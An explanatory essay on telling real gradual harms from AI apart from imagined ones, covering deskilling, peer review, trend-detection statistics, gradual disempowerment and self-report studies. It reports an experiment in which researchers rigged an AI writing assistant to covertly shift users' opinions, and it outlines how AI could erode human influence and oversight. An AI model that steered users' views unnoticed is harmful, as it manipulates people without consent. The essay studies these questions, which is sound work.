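# How to tell whether gradual harms from AI are real or imagined

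## What a gradual harm is and what would make one real

A gradual harm is damage that builds up in small steps over months or years, without a single event to mark it. Factory noise, for example, can damage a worker's hearing over many shifts, and the worker may notice only when conversation becomes difficult. Since ChatGPT brought conversational artificial intelligence (AI) to a wide public in late 2022, researchers and governments have asked whether AI causes this kind of harm. People who rely on it may slowly lose skills, judgement or relationships, and institutions such as schools, courts and scientific journals may gradually work less well. Some of this decline may be imaginary, since people have often feared the effects of new technologies. Telling real decline from imagined decline takes care, because neither has an obvious moment when something went wrong.

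### How a gradual harm differs from an incident

Most efforts to track harm from AI count incidents. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, or a chatbot leaks customers' records, investigators have a date, a place and a victim to start from. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, calls for an "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Another collection, the AIAAIC repository, calls for a "sudden" event, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a wider definition, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads, even indirectly, to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the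 environment. A slow decline in a profession's competence could fit that definition. But the OECD's monitor identifies cases by grouping news articles about the same event, so it will miss a decline that no newspaper reports as an event.

Adding incidents together helps with part of the problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) contrasts California's AI law SB 53, which refers to "a single incident", with European rules that make financial firms group computer failures sharing a root cause. One of the paper's test cases is the image generator Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image was of modest severity on the scale, but together they were grave. These harms can be added up because every image is an event with a victim, whereas a gradual harm may involve no events to add up.

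*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) summarises a disputed study of doctors examining the bowel. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before an AI detector was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. No single missed growth could reveal such a loss of skill, because good doctors miss some too.

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, could decline in the same way. Each AI-written review might look passable while reviewing as a whole gets worse at sorting good work from bad. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It examined reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and found that the AI reviews resembled one another, which it called a "hivemind" effect. On 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews, human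 scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did (0.82 against 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). However, acceptance is not the same as quality, and the human and AI scores together predicted acceptance best, at 0.88.

### Four questions for any claim of harm

Anyone who says that AI is causing a gradual harm needs to answer four questions. Has something changed? Is the change bad? Did AI cause it? Does it last?

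Evidence can show that something has changed without showing that AI is causing lasting harm. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML, another of the big machine-learning conferences, rose 277%, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. That rise doesn't show that AI is wrecking peer review there, though it might be. More papers become a problem if reviewers cope by judging carelessly, and a count of submissions doesn't measure that. The count also doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Submissions to CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, grew by 112% over the same years, and its authors had the same chatbots, so something besides the availability of chatbots probably explains much of the gap between the two conferences. We also don't know whether the growth will last, since organisers could cap submissions next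 year.

Kim and colleagues then gathered evidence about cause by randomly assigning some of ICML's papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One banned large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots), and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing prose. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5–7% longer, and senior reviewers rated them slightly higher. These results are reassuring, but 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted in a later survey that they had used an LLM anyway, so the trial compared two rules rather than LLM use with no use. It also covered only one round of reviewing, which is too short a time for habits to decay.

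People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a change is bad. Organisers of the AAAI-26 conference added AI reviews to the human ones and surveyed the participants. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. A reader who cares most about catching errors may call that progress, but someone who cares about independent judgement may disagree. Effects on individuals are hard to judge for the same reason. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that advice is supposed to change people, and that a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. They ask researchers to specify the adverse outcome and then examine its relationship to AI use, which helps them avoid treating every change as harm.

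Short studies are least able to show how long an effect lasts. Brain scans of people using a chatbot may show altered activity, just as someone using a calculator presumably does less mental arithmetic at the time. But a researcher cautioned in Nautilus that such scans capture how people approach one task at one moment and do not establish lasting effects.

### Four outcomes and what the errors cost

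A harm is either there or not, and people either believe in it or do not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The harm is real | The harm is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People believe in it** | Real harm seen: they can limit the damage | False alarm: they pay for a needless remedy and may give up something useful |
| **People do not believe in it** | Real harm missed: the damage goes on growing | Correct dismissal: they can turn to other problems |

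A real harm does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If a hospital misses a decline in how well its doctors work without AI, the doctors who still have that skill may retire before anyone asks them to teach it. A false alarm does harm that is easier to overlook, because it falls on people who would have benefited, such as a pupil whose school bans a good tutoring program or a patient whose clinic switches off a detector that works. Rules also tend to stay in place after the fears that produced them have faded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

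With the same evidence, anyone who wants to miss fewer real harms has to accept more false alarms, much as a more sensitive smoke detector goes off more often for burnt toast. Only better evidence reduces both. The table is also a simplification, because an average can hide a subgroup that suffers, as Li and colleagues note. A tool can therefore do no harm on the whole and still seriously harm a few people.

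### The statistical terms

Researchers need a *baseline* to tell whether something has changed. A baseline is the level of a skill or indicator before AI came into use. (An indicator is a quantity researchers measure repeatedly because they think it tracks a harm they cannot measure directly.) For example, if a factory's workers never had their hearing tested when they started, no one can tell later how much hearing they lost to the noise.

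The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people or institutions without AI. Someone who takes a tablet for a cold and feels better in a week would probably have felt better just as soon without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group, ideally one they choose at random.

A *confounder* is another cause that changed at the same time and could explain the trend. Road accidents may rise on days when many people carry umbrellas, but the rain causes the accidents. Critics of the bowel-examination study suspect a confounder there too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds.

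A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that a study's data are compatible with, usually at the 95% level. A poll of 1,000 voters that puts a candidate on 52% has an interval of roughly 49% to 55%, so the candidate could be behind. When the interval for a change includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

An *odds ratio* is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by the odds in another; 1 means no difference. Suppose 20 of 100 guests who ate the salad fall ill, and 10 of 100 who didn't eat it. The odds are 20 to 80 for the salad eaters and 10 to 90 for the rest, so the odds ratio is 2.25, although the salad eaters were only twice as likely to fall ill. For common outcomes, the odds ratio can exaggerate the difference in likelihood far more.

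The *base rate* is how common something is in the whole group researchers are counting. If 30 of an office's 3,000 staff have a headache on the day the coffee changes, that is little reason to blame the coffee when 30 have one every day. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data in which about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 490,000 people, showed signs consistent with crises such as psychosis or mania. That is a large number, but to judge whether ChatGPT contributes, researchers would also need to know how common such signs are in a comparable population in an ordinary week.

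*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a test using the usual threshold for statistical significance would detect the bias about once in twenty attempts with ten tosses, and nearly four times in five with two hundred. So when a small study finds no effect, it may have had little chance of detecting one.

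### When losing a skill is a harm

Even a lasting loss of skill that AI plainly caused may hurt nobody. Deskilling means becoming worse at doing a task without AI as a result of relying on a tool. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars and gain GPS. The paper's main concern is *situational disempowerment*, in which a person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values in a given situation. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars need not involve any of these. On the paper's account, deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. They probably need to be able to weigh an argument for that, but not to do long division.

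The US Navy's experience complicates the example. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) recounts that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000 and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. In 2015 the Academy brought it back on orders from the Chief of Naval Operations, because electrical faults, satellite malfunctions or a cyberattack could leave a ship without GPS. The restored training took only three hours of an existing course. Losing a skill can therefore matter a great deal in a rare emergency, even if it makes no difference on ordinary days.

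Losing a skill is a particular problem with AI because people often have to check its work. A doctor who can no longer spot a growth unaided is also less able to notice when the AI detector has missed one. Bengio and colleagues mention the argument that weaker human judgement could erode oversight of AI in critical sectors in this way, though they class such wider effects as highly speculative.

How far a loss spreads also matters. Cash and colleagues separate learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic abilities, such as working memory and attention. Skills need practice, so they expect people who hand all of that practice over to AI to lose some skill. Basic abilities barely respond to training, which the researchers take as a reason to think AI will not easily erode them either. That inference is plausible but uncertain, because schooling seems to be associated with modest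 changes in basic abilities, and the effects of using AI for decades or from early childhood remain unknown.

### Too late, or a moral panic?

Li and colleagues worry that slow harms will escape attention until they are severe. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a user's shrinking willingness to consider other views leaves no such record. The cause is also hard to establish. Someone who grows more isolated while talking to an assistant may be isolated because of it, or may be talking to it because they are isolated. The user may not notice the harm either. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that a harm's timescale helps determine whether its victim can perceive it. The most far-reaching version of the worry is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their part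 in them. These concerns are a good reason to look for gradual harms, but the difficulty of seeing a harm is not evidence that it exists, because an imaginary harm would be just as hard to see.

The opposing worry is that talk of slow decline is a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen coined the phrase for intense public fear about a threat to society's values that the media amplify and that leads to calls for control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to reactions to a long series of new media. Critics of novels, for example, feared that easy reading would bypass the critical faculties. People now say much the same of chatbots. Still, the label describes how the public reacts, and the public can overreact to a real threat.

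A panic could also draw attention away from harms that are already documented. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further and treats alarm from AI companies' own leaders as marketing, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. But both criticise talk of catastrophe, and slow harms are not clearly speculative in the same way. Hanna and Bender describe one such harm when they call synthetic text a pollutant that leaves people worse off the longer it spreads.

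Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others headlines about its present harms, headlines about its benefits, or no headlines. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised concern about catastrophe without consistently lowering concern about present harms. In one experiment, participants who saw them rated present harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment did not reproduce the drop. The results are evidence against the claim that alarming headlines distract people from other harms. They don't show whether headlines about slow decline would do so,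 or whether research money and legislators' time, which are more limited than concern, go to the wrong problems.

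## Theory: why slow harms are seen late

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence to AI without any AI system deceiving or attacking anyone. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep making choices that looked sensible when they made them, so they might not react in time. Smaller harms, such as a loss of skill, can also go unnoticed for years, and researchers who study fish stocks, weather and the atmosphere have worked out some of the reasons.

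### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, although the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit. Kulveit and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They think it may matter more that the systems need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP (the value of everything the economy produces) pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap, since workers spend most of their wages. A company that ignored people would therefore struggle to find staff or customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas need living people to spread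 them, so a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them.

AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people. If machines do most of the work, wages shrink as a share of income and people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. The closest precedent in the paper is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar revenue and so depends less on taxpayers. Police and soldiers sometimes refuse to act against a crowd, but a government with automated forces would no longer have to worry about that.

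People may not stop such a process, because each step rewards whoever takes it. A company that lets a good AI system make its investment decisions earns more, and a rival that insists on human approval for everything falls behind. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the first companies and politicians to hand over decisions would do well, which would encourage their competitors to copy them. Later, a board that overruled its AI might see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and students may stop investing in any skill they expect AI to take over. People then get worse at that work, which makes replacing them look even more sensible.

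The usual statistics could look healthy for much of this time. GDP could grow quickly and crime could fall while people's share of economic and political decisions shrank. In a simplified model illustrated in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so an economist watching only wages would be reassured until late in the process.

Attempts to fix the problem could also move it elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent, and that in the extreme case competition from AI systems could leave people unable to secure even land, energy and food.

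### Which premises people could check early

Statisticians already measure how much the economy needs human work by tracking labour's share of GDP. In the US, that share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a sustained fall would be an early sign that the economy relies less on people. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's own share of GDP, along with indicators for culture and politics. None of these measures is conclusive alone. Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a steady share today doesn't rule out a fall in ten years.

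The next premise, that institutions serve people less well once the institutions need those people less, is harder to check. Researchers can study it without waiting for AI by comparing countries that depend on oil income with countries that depend on taxes. The comparison is suggestive at best, because those countries differ in many other ways. Norway has a great deal of oil, yet its government is responsive, perhaps because the country was a democracy before it found the oil.

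The most important claim is that disempowerment would be irreversible, and nobody can observe that until it is too late to help. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that many institutions have no outside reference point for how well they serve people. Early evidence could therefore confirm that AI is replacing people without showing that disempowerment will follow.

### Why the process might correct itself

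Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people in the past have organised against technologies, regulated them and fought over them. Beliefs about AI also affect what happens. Just as a rumour of failure can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money, fear of AI could bring strikes, new laws or serious conflict well before machines could do most jobs. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. If so, places that adopt it late could learn from early adopters, and slow adoption would give voters and regulators more chances to change course.

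This objection weakens the forecast more than the warning. It gives good reason to doubt that present trends will simply continue, but Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, and some of the conflicts resistance might cause could themselves be disasters. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance more than the objection suggests. They argue that those who held back would lose out to competitors, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The tobacco example supports both sides, because many governments eventually restricted smoking, but only after a great many people had died from it.

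80,000 Hours lists further reasons for doubt, including the possibility that advanced AI will help people solve the problem, and says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are. That seems the right attitude to the full argument. But the reply about self-correction holds only if people notice the harm while they can still do something about it.

### Shifting baselines

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, described one reason people may not notice a slow decline. In a 1995 paper he observed that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses from there. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. If a stock shrinks by 1% a year, a scientist with a 30-year career sees it fall by about 26%. Over three such careers in a row it falls by about 60%, but none of the three scientists sees most of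 that loss. A teacher who started work in 2024 is in a similar position, having never marked a year of essays that pupils wrote without access to a chatbot.

Baselines can also shift quickly within one person's memory. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week, and compared that week's temperature with the local average for 1981–1990. Unusual cold in a cold season made people talk about the weather, but in counties that had had the same unusual cold for about five years running, people no longer remarked on it. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from the weather two to eight years earlier,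 with the most recent of those years counting most.

People might have stopped remarking on the cold because they had learned to live with it. To test this, Moore and colleagues measured how positive or negative the wording was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still went with more negative wording after five to ten years of exposure, so the discomfort apparently continued after people stopped finding its cause unusual. Moore and colleagues also applied the same shifting baseline to a high-emissions climate projection. Despite large warming over the century, people would find 26% of years cooler than they expected.

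Twitter users are not a random sample of the population, and the wording of a post is only a rough guide to mood. The estimates for hot weather were also less precise than those for cold. And people's sense of their own skills may not shift at the same speed as their sense of the weather. Still, the study shows that silence about a change is poor evidence that the change has stopped mattering. Moore and colleagues suspect that people get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily than to average temperatures, which would fit the pattern that people notice incidents more easily than gradual harms.

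Memory can also make the past look better than it was. In the illusion of moral decline, for example, people wrongly believe that others have become less kind and honest. A written baseline protects against both mistakes. If a hospital records this year how well its doctors work without AI, it will not have to rely on anyone's memory in 2036.

### How long a trend takes to show

Even with good records, people have to wait, because any indicator goes up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with the harm. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how long the wait is for monthly measurements of quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. For yearly readings, the same reasoning gives approximately:

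years needed ≈ ∛(12 × 3.3² × (noise ÷ trend)²)

The *trend* is the true change per year. The *noise* is the typical size of the random ups and downs around the trend, measured as a standard deviation. Only their ratio matters, so a small decline in a steady indicator can show up sooner than a large decline in an erratic one.

The 3.3 reflects how sure the analyst wants to be. By the usual 95% standard, an analyst reports a trend when the estimate is more than twice its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate). Because luck pushes estimates up or down, a true trend of two standard errors would pass that test only about half the time, while a true trend of 3.3 standard errors would pass about 90% of the time. The 12 comes from fitting a straight line to evenly spaced readings. The cube root arises because extra years both supply more readings and give the trend more time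 to move the indicator from its starting point.

Suppose a profession takes a yearly test of unassisted performance. The average score varies by about 1 point from year to year by chance, and AI is lowering it by 0.2 points a year. The noise is five times the trend, so the formula gives the cube root of 12 × 10.89 × 25, which is about 15 years. By that time the score has fallen by 3 points. The wait changes a good deal with the conditions:

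| Conditions | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Yearly readings, noise of 1 point, decline of 0.2 points a year | about 15 |
| The same, with half the noise or twice the decline | about 9 |
| The same, with half the decline | about 24 |
| The same, with an even chance of detection instead of 90% | about 11 |
| Independent monthly readings, each with noise of 1 point | about 6.5 |
| Monthly readings whose noise has a correlation of 0.5 | about 9 |

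Correlation here means that one month's noise resembles the previous month's. It runs from 0, where the months are unrelated, to 1, where each month's noise fully determines the next. A flu outbreak or a staff shortage can lower scores for several months in a row, which looks like the start of a decline. Weatherhead and colleagues warn that analysts who ignore this correlation can report a statistically significant trend that the data do not support.

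Monthly readings shorten the wait only if they add information. If the profession tests 1,200 people once a year, and most of the noise comes from who happens to sit the test, then testing 100 of them each month makes each reading noisier, and the wait is still about 15 years. Testing 1,200 people every month would shorten the wait, as would a more consistent test. Researchers can also subtract the scores of a similar group that doesn't use AI, which removes some of the noise that both groups share.

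How long it takes to detect a trend also depends on what researchers measure and where. For ultraviolet radiation, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a trend of 5% per decade would take about 15 years of data in Salt Lake City and 24 in Bismarck, North Dakota. These estimates are uncertain. For ozone readings at Tateno in Japan, the estimate was about 14 years, but it could have been anywhere from 9 to 20 if researchers had only two years of data from which to estimate the correlation.

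A change in the test can be worse than noise. If examiners redesign the test halfway through and nobody knows how much easier or harder it has become, detecting a real decline takes roughly 50% longer. Analysts who overlook the redesign can also find a decline that never happened. In a 15-year series, a new test that lowers everyone's score by 1 point halfway through creates a false decline of about 0.1 points a year, half the size of the real one in the example. Examiners can avoid most of these problems by running the old and new tests side by side for a while.

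It is unsurprising, then, that evidence about AI is still thin. With four yearly readings, such as 2023 to 2026, and noise of 1 point, an analyst could reliably detect a decline only if it were at least about 1.5 points a year, more than seven times the decline in the example. A flat series of that length is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The formula also assumes a steady decline, while a real harm might speed up or level off, and it does not test whether AI caused the decline.

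### The danger of watching too many indicators

Watching many indicators at once, such as test scores, wages, loneliness and trust in courts, makes it less likely that a harm will be missed but more likely that there will be a false alarm. Suppose that AI is doing no harm and that analysts test 50 independent indicators at the 5% level. Each has a 5% chance of showing a significant trend by luck, so on average 2.5 of them will. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Some of these chance trends will look like improvements, but the ones that look like declines are more likely to make the news.

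Real indicators are rarely independent. A recession can affect wages, loneliness and trust together, so false alarms tend to come in groups. The average number of false alarms stays at 2.5, but analysts may see none for a long time and then several at once. Such a group can look like strong evidence because the indicators seem to confirm one another.

Analysts can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each indicator. Testing each of the 50 at the 0.1% level instead of the 5% level lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it lengthens the wait for the yearly test in the example from about 15 years to about 18. It is often better to name a few indicators in advance and treat surprises among the rest as ideas to check on new data, since a fluke has only about a one in twenty chance of being significant again.

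### The Collingridge dilemma

Evidence of a slow harm may become clear only after the technology has become hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can change a new technology fairly easily, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. Once they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, other technologies had developed around the car and would have had to change with it.

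People do sometimes bring harmful technologies under control, so the dilemma can't be taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of mostly environmental cases and finds many successes. Countries had millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but regulation did catch up. With nuclear power and passenger aircraft, engineers and regulators built in several layers of protection before they fully understood the risks. This was possible because a fairly small number of expert organisations ran the systems and almost everyone agreed that an accident would be terrible.

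Gradual harms from AI lack most of these advantages. The review finds risks harder to manage when people have only recently discovered how the harm happens, when the harm depends heavily on how people behave, or when the technology is loosely defined. It gives AI as an example of a loosely defined technology. Loss of skill also depends on behaviour, since one doctor may use an AI detector to check her judgement and another to replace it. Catching up late works only if the damage is still reversible, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

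Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can know how much to buy without predicting roughly how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance, because many technologies fall between unknown and fully understood. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Croy's objection is strong where flexibility is expensive, as it would be if a country kept a complete second workforce in case its AI systems failed. It is much weaker against having a hospital's doctors work without AI for a few days a year, which costs little and would both reveal a loss of skill and help prevent it.

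## Surveys and self-reports: whether people notice effects on themselves

Asking doctors whether their skills have slipped is even easier than having them work without AI for a few days, so much of the public discussion of gradual harms relies on surveys. Survey answers are good evidence only if people can tell how AI is affecting them. Researchers can check this by asking people about an effect and also measuring it. In several studies that did both, people were badly wrong.

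### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers who took part had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers noted how long each task took and usually recorded their screens.

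Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off. A group of 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and a group of 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The slowdown finding is dated, because it came from early-2025 tools and a few programmers who knew their own code so well that AI had little to add. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR's February 2026 follow-up found a much weaker effect among newly recruited programmers. The gap between what the original programmers believed and what their time logs showed still matters. They did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also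 said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

People can also be right about how AI affects them and still miss harm to others. *Vibe Coding* describes a 2025 industry survey in which most programmers felt that AI had boosted their work. Work records collected by the company Faros AI showed that time spent reviewing code was rising steeply. By May 2026, when the records covered 22,000 programmers, the individual gains were still there, but review time and bugs per programmer had grown several times faster. A survey that asked programmers only about their own output would have found the gains but missed the increases in review time and bugs.

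### Test-takers who overestimated their scores

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school entrance test, and asked them how well they had done. The participants scored about three points higher than a reference population, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Their estimates were therefore about seven points above the reference level, more than twice the real improvement. A second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings.

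Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that researchers promised participants extra pay for accurate estimates, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. Most participants prompted ChatGPT only once per problem, and many pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Someone who hasn't worked through a problem has little basis for judging whether the solution is right. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less accurate, so a survey of well-informed users would not necessarily give better answers.

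AI probably did not cause the whole four-point error, since people tend to overrate themselves without it too. The study also measured people's performance with AI in a single session, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a decline in their unassisted performance.

### Opinions that moved without people noticing

People can't check their own opinions the way a programmer can check a clock or a test-taker can check the answers. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side. When one participant typed "In my view", for example, it suggested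 an argument that the death penalty was unconstitutional.

Afterwards, participants rated their own position from 1 to 5. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not. Even people who had accepted none of its suggestions moved. Yet roughly three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most were unaware that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

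The researchers could detect the shift only because they had a comparison group. A participant could not know what opinion she would have formed on her own. The influence may also have been hard to notice because an assistant's arguments look more balanced to someone who has come to agree with them. Participants who read the same suggestions as ordinary text changed their opinions less, which suggests that part of the effect came from working the assistant's views into one's own writing.

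This experiment did not measure enough to show a gradual harm. Participants gave their opinions soon after writing, so it is unclear whether the shift would fade within days or build up in people who use such an assistant every week. A change of mind is also not always harmful. But the result does show that the survey question "Has AI changed your views?" would miss many of the people whose views AI had changed.

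### Writers who objected but kept the AI text

People sometimes accept an effect even after being told about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. One of three AI models then wrote another version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

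A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. With AI's help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed better educated, with an odds ratio of 5.3. When writers rated how acceptable such changes would be, they gave "clearer" an average of about 81 out of 100 and "more extreme" 35. So they were accepting text that made them seem more extreme, even though they disliked the idea of that change.

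Röttger and colleagues tested whether the writers had failed to realise this could happen. In a second study of 669 new writers, some saw a warning about the effects that people disliked, such as AI's tendency to make opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That may go a little too far, because a writer can believe a general warning about AI and still miss the problem in a particular paragraph.

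A third study better supports the idea that writers were making a trade-off. The researchers generated several AI drafts and picked the one they predicted would change the writer's apparent position least. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% without this selection. The selected drafts also gave writers less of the apparent confidence and clarity they wanted.

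A survey of the writers' attitudes and a record of their choices would therefore support different conclusions. Sharma and colleagues found a related pattern in chatbot logs, where users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. Approval is weak evidence that a tool has done no harm, but it isn't evidence of harm either. In the political writing study, "distortion" meant a difference from the writer's own paragraph, which could itself misrepresent the writer's views if it was clumsily written. When writers preferred the AI text, about half the time they said it was because it better reflected their opinion. The stakes were also low, and people might edit more carefully before sending a letter to their employer.

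### When self-reports are accurate

People do know some things about their own performance. The programmers in METR's trial were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be perfect. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. This suggests that people can often judge how hard a task is but struggle to judge what AI has changed. Judging the change requires knowing how the same task would have gone otherwise, which they haven't experienced.

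People can therefore judge their present ability accurately and still miss a loss. A pupil who correctly expects to get four questions out of six right may not know that she would have got five if she had practised without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which high-school students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse on a later exam without it, and did not notice the decline. Researchers would probably learn more by asking people each year which tasks they can do without AI than by asking whether AI has made them worse. Testing a small sample of respondents would show how far to trust the answers.

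Telling people about their own behaviour may also work better than a general warning. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers on request, and then take a test without AI. Between exercises, the researchers told some participants how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. This roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their test results. But practising fractions is very different from writing about politics, so the kind of warning may not be the main reason this one worked and the others failed.

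### Fear of losing skills

Most surveys measure only people's answers, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. Lenharo (2026) reported in the Nature article *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Wolters Kluwer asked respondents "How concerned are you about deskilling?", and the report discusses deskilling as a risk to clinicians in general. A respondent could express concern while feeling quite safe about their own skills.

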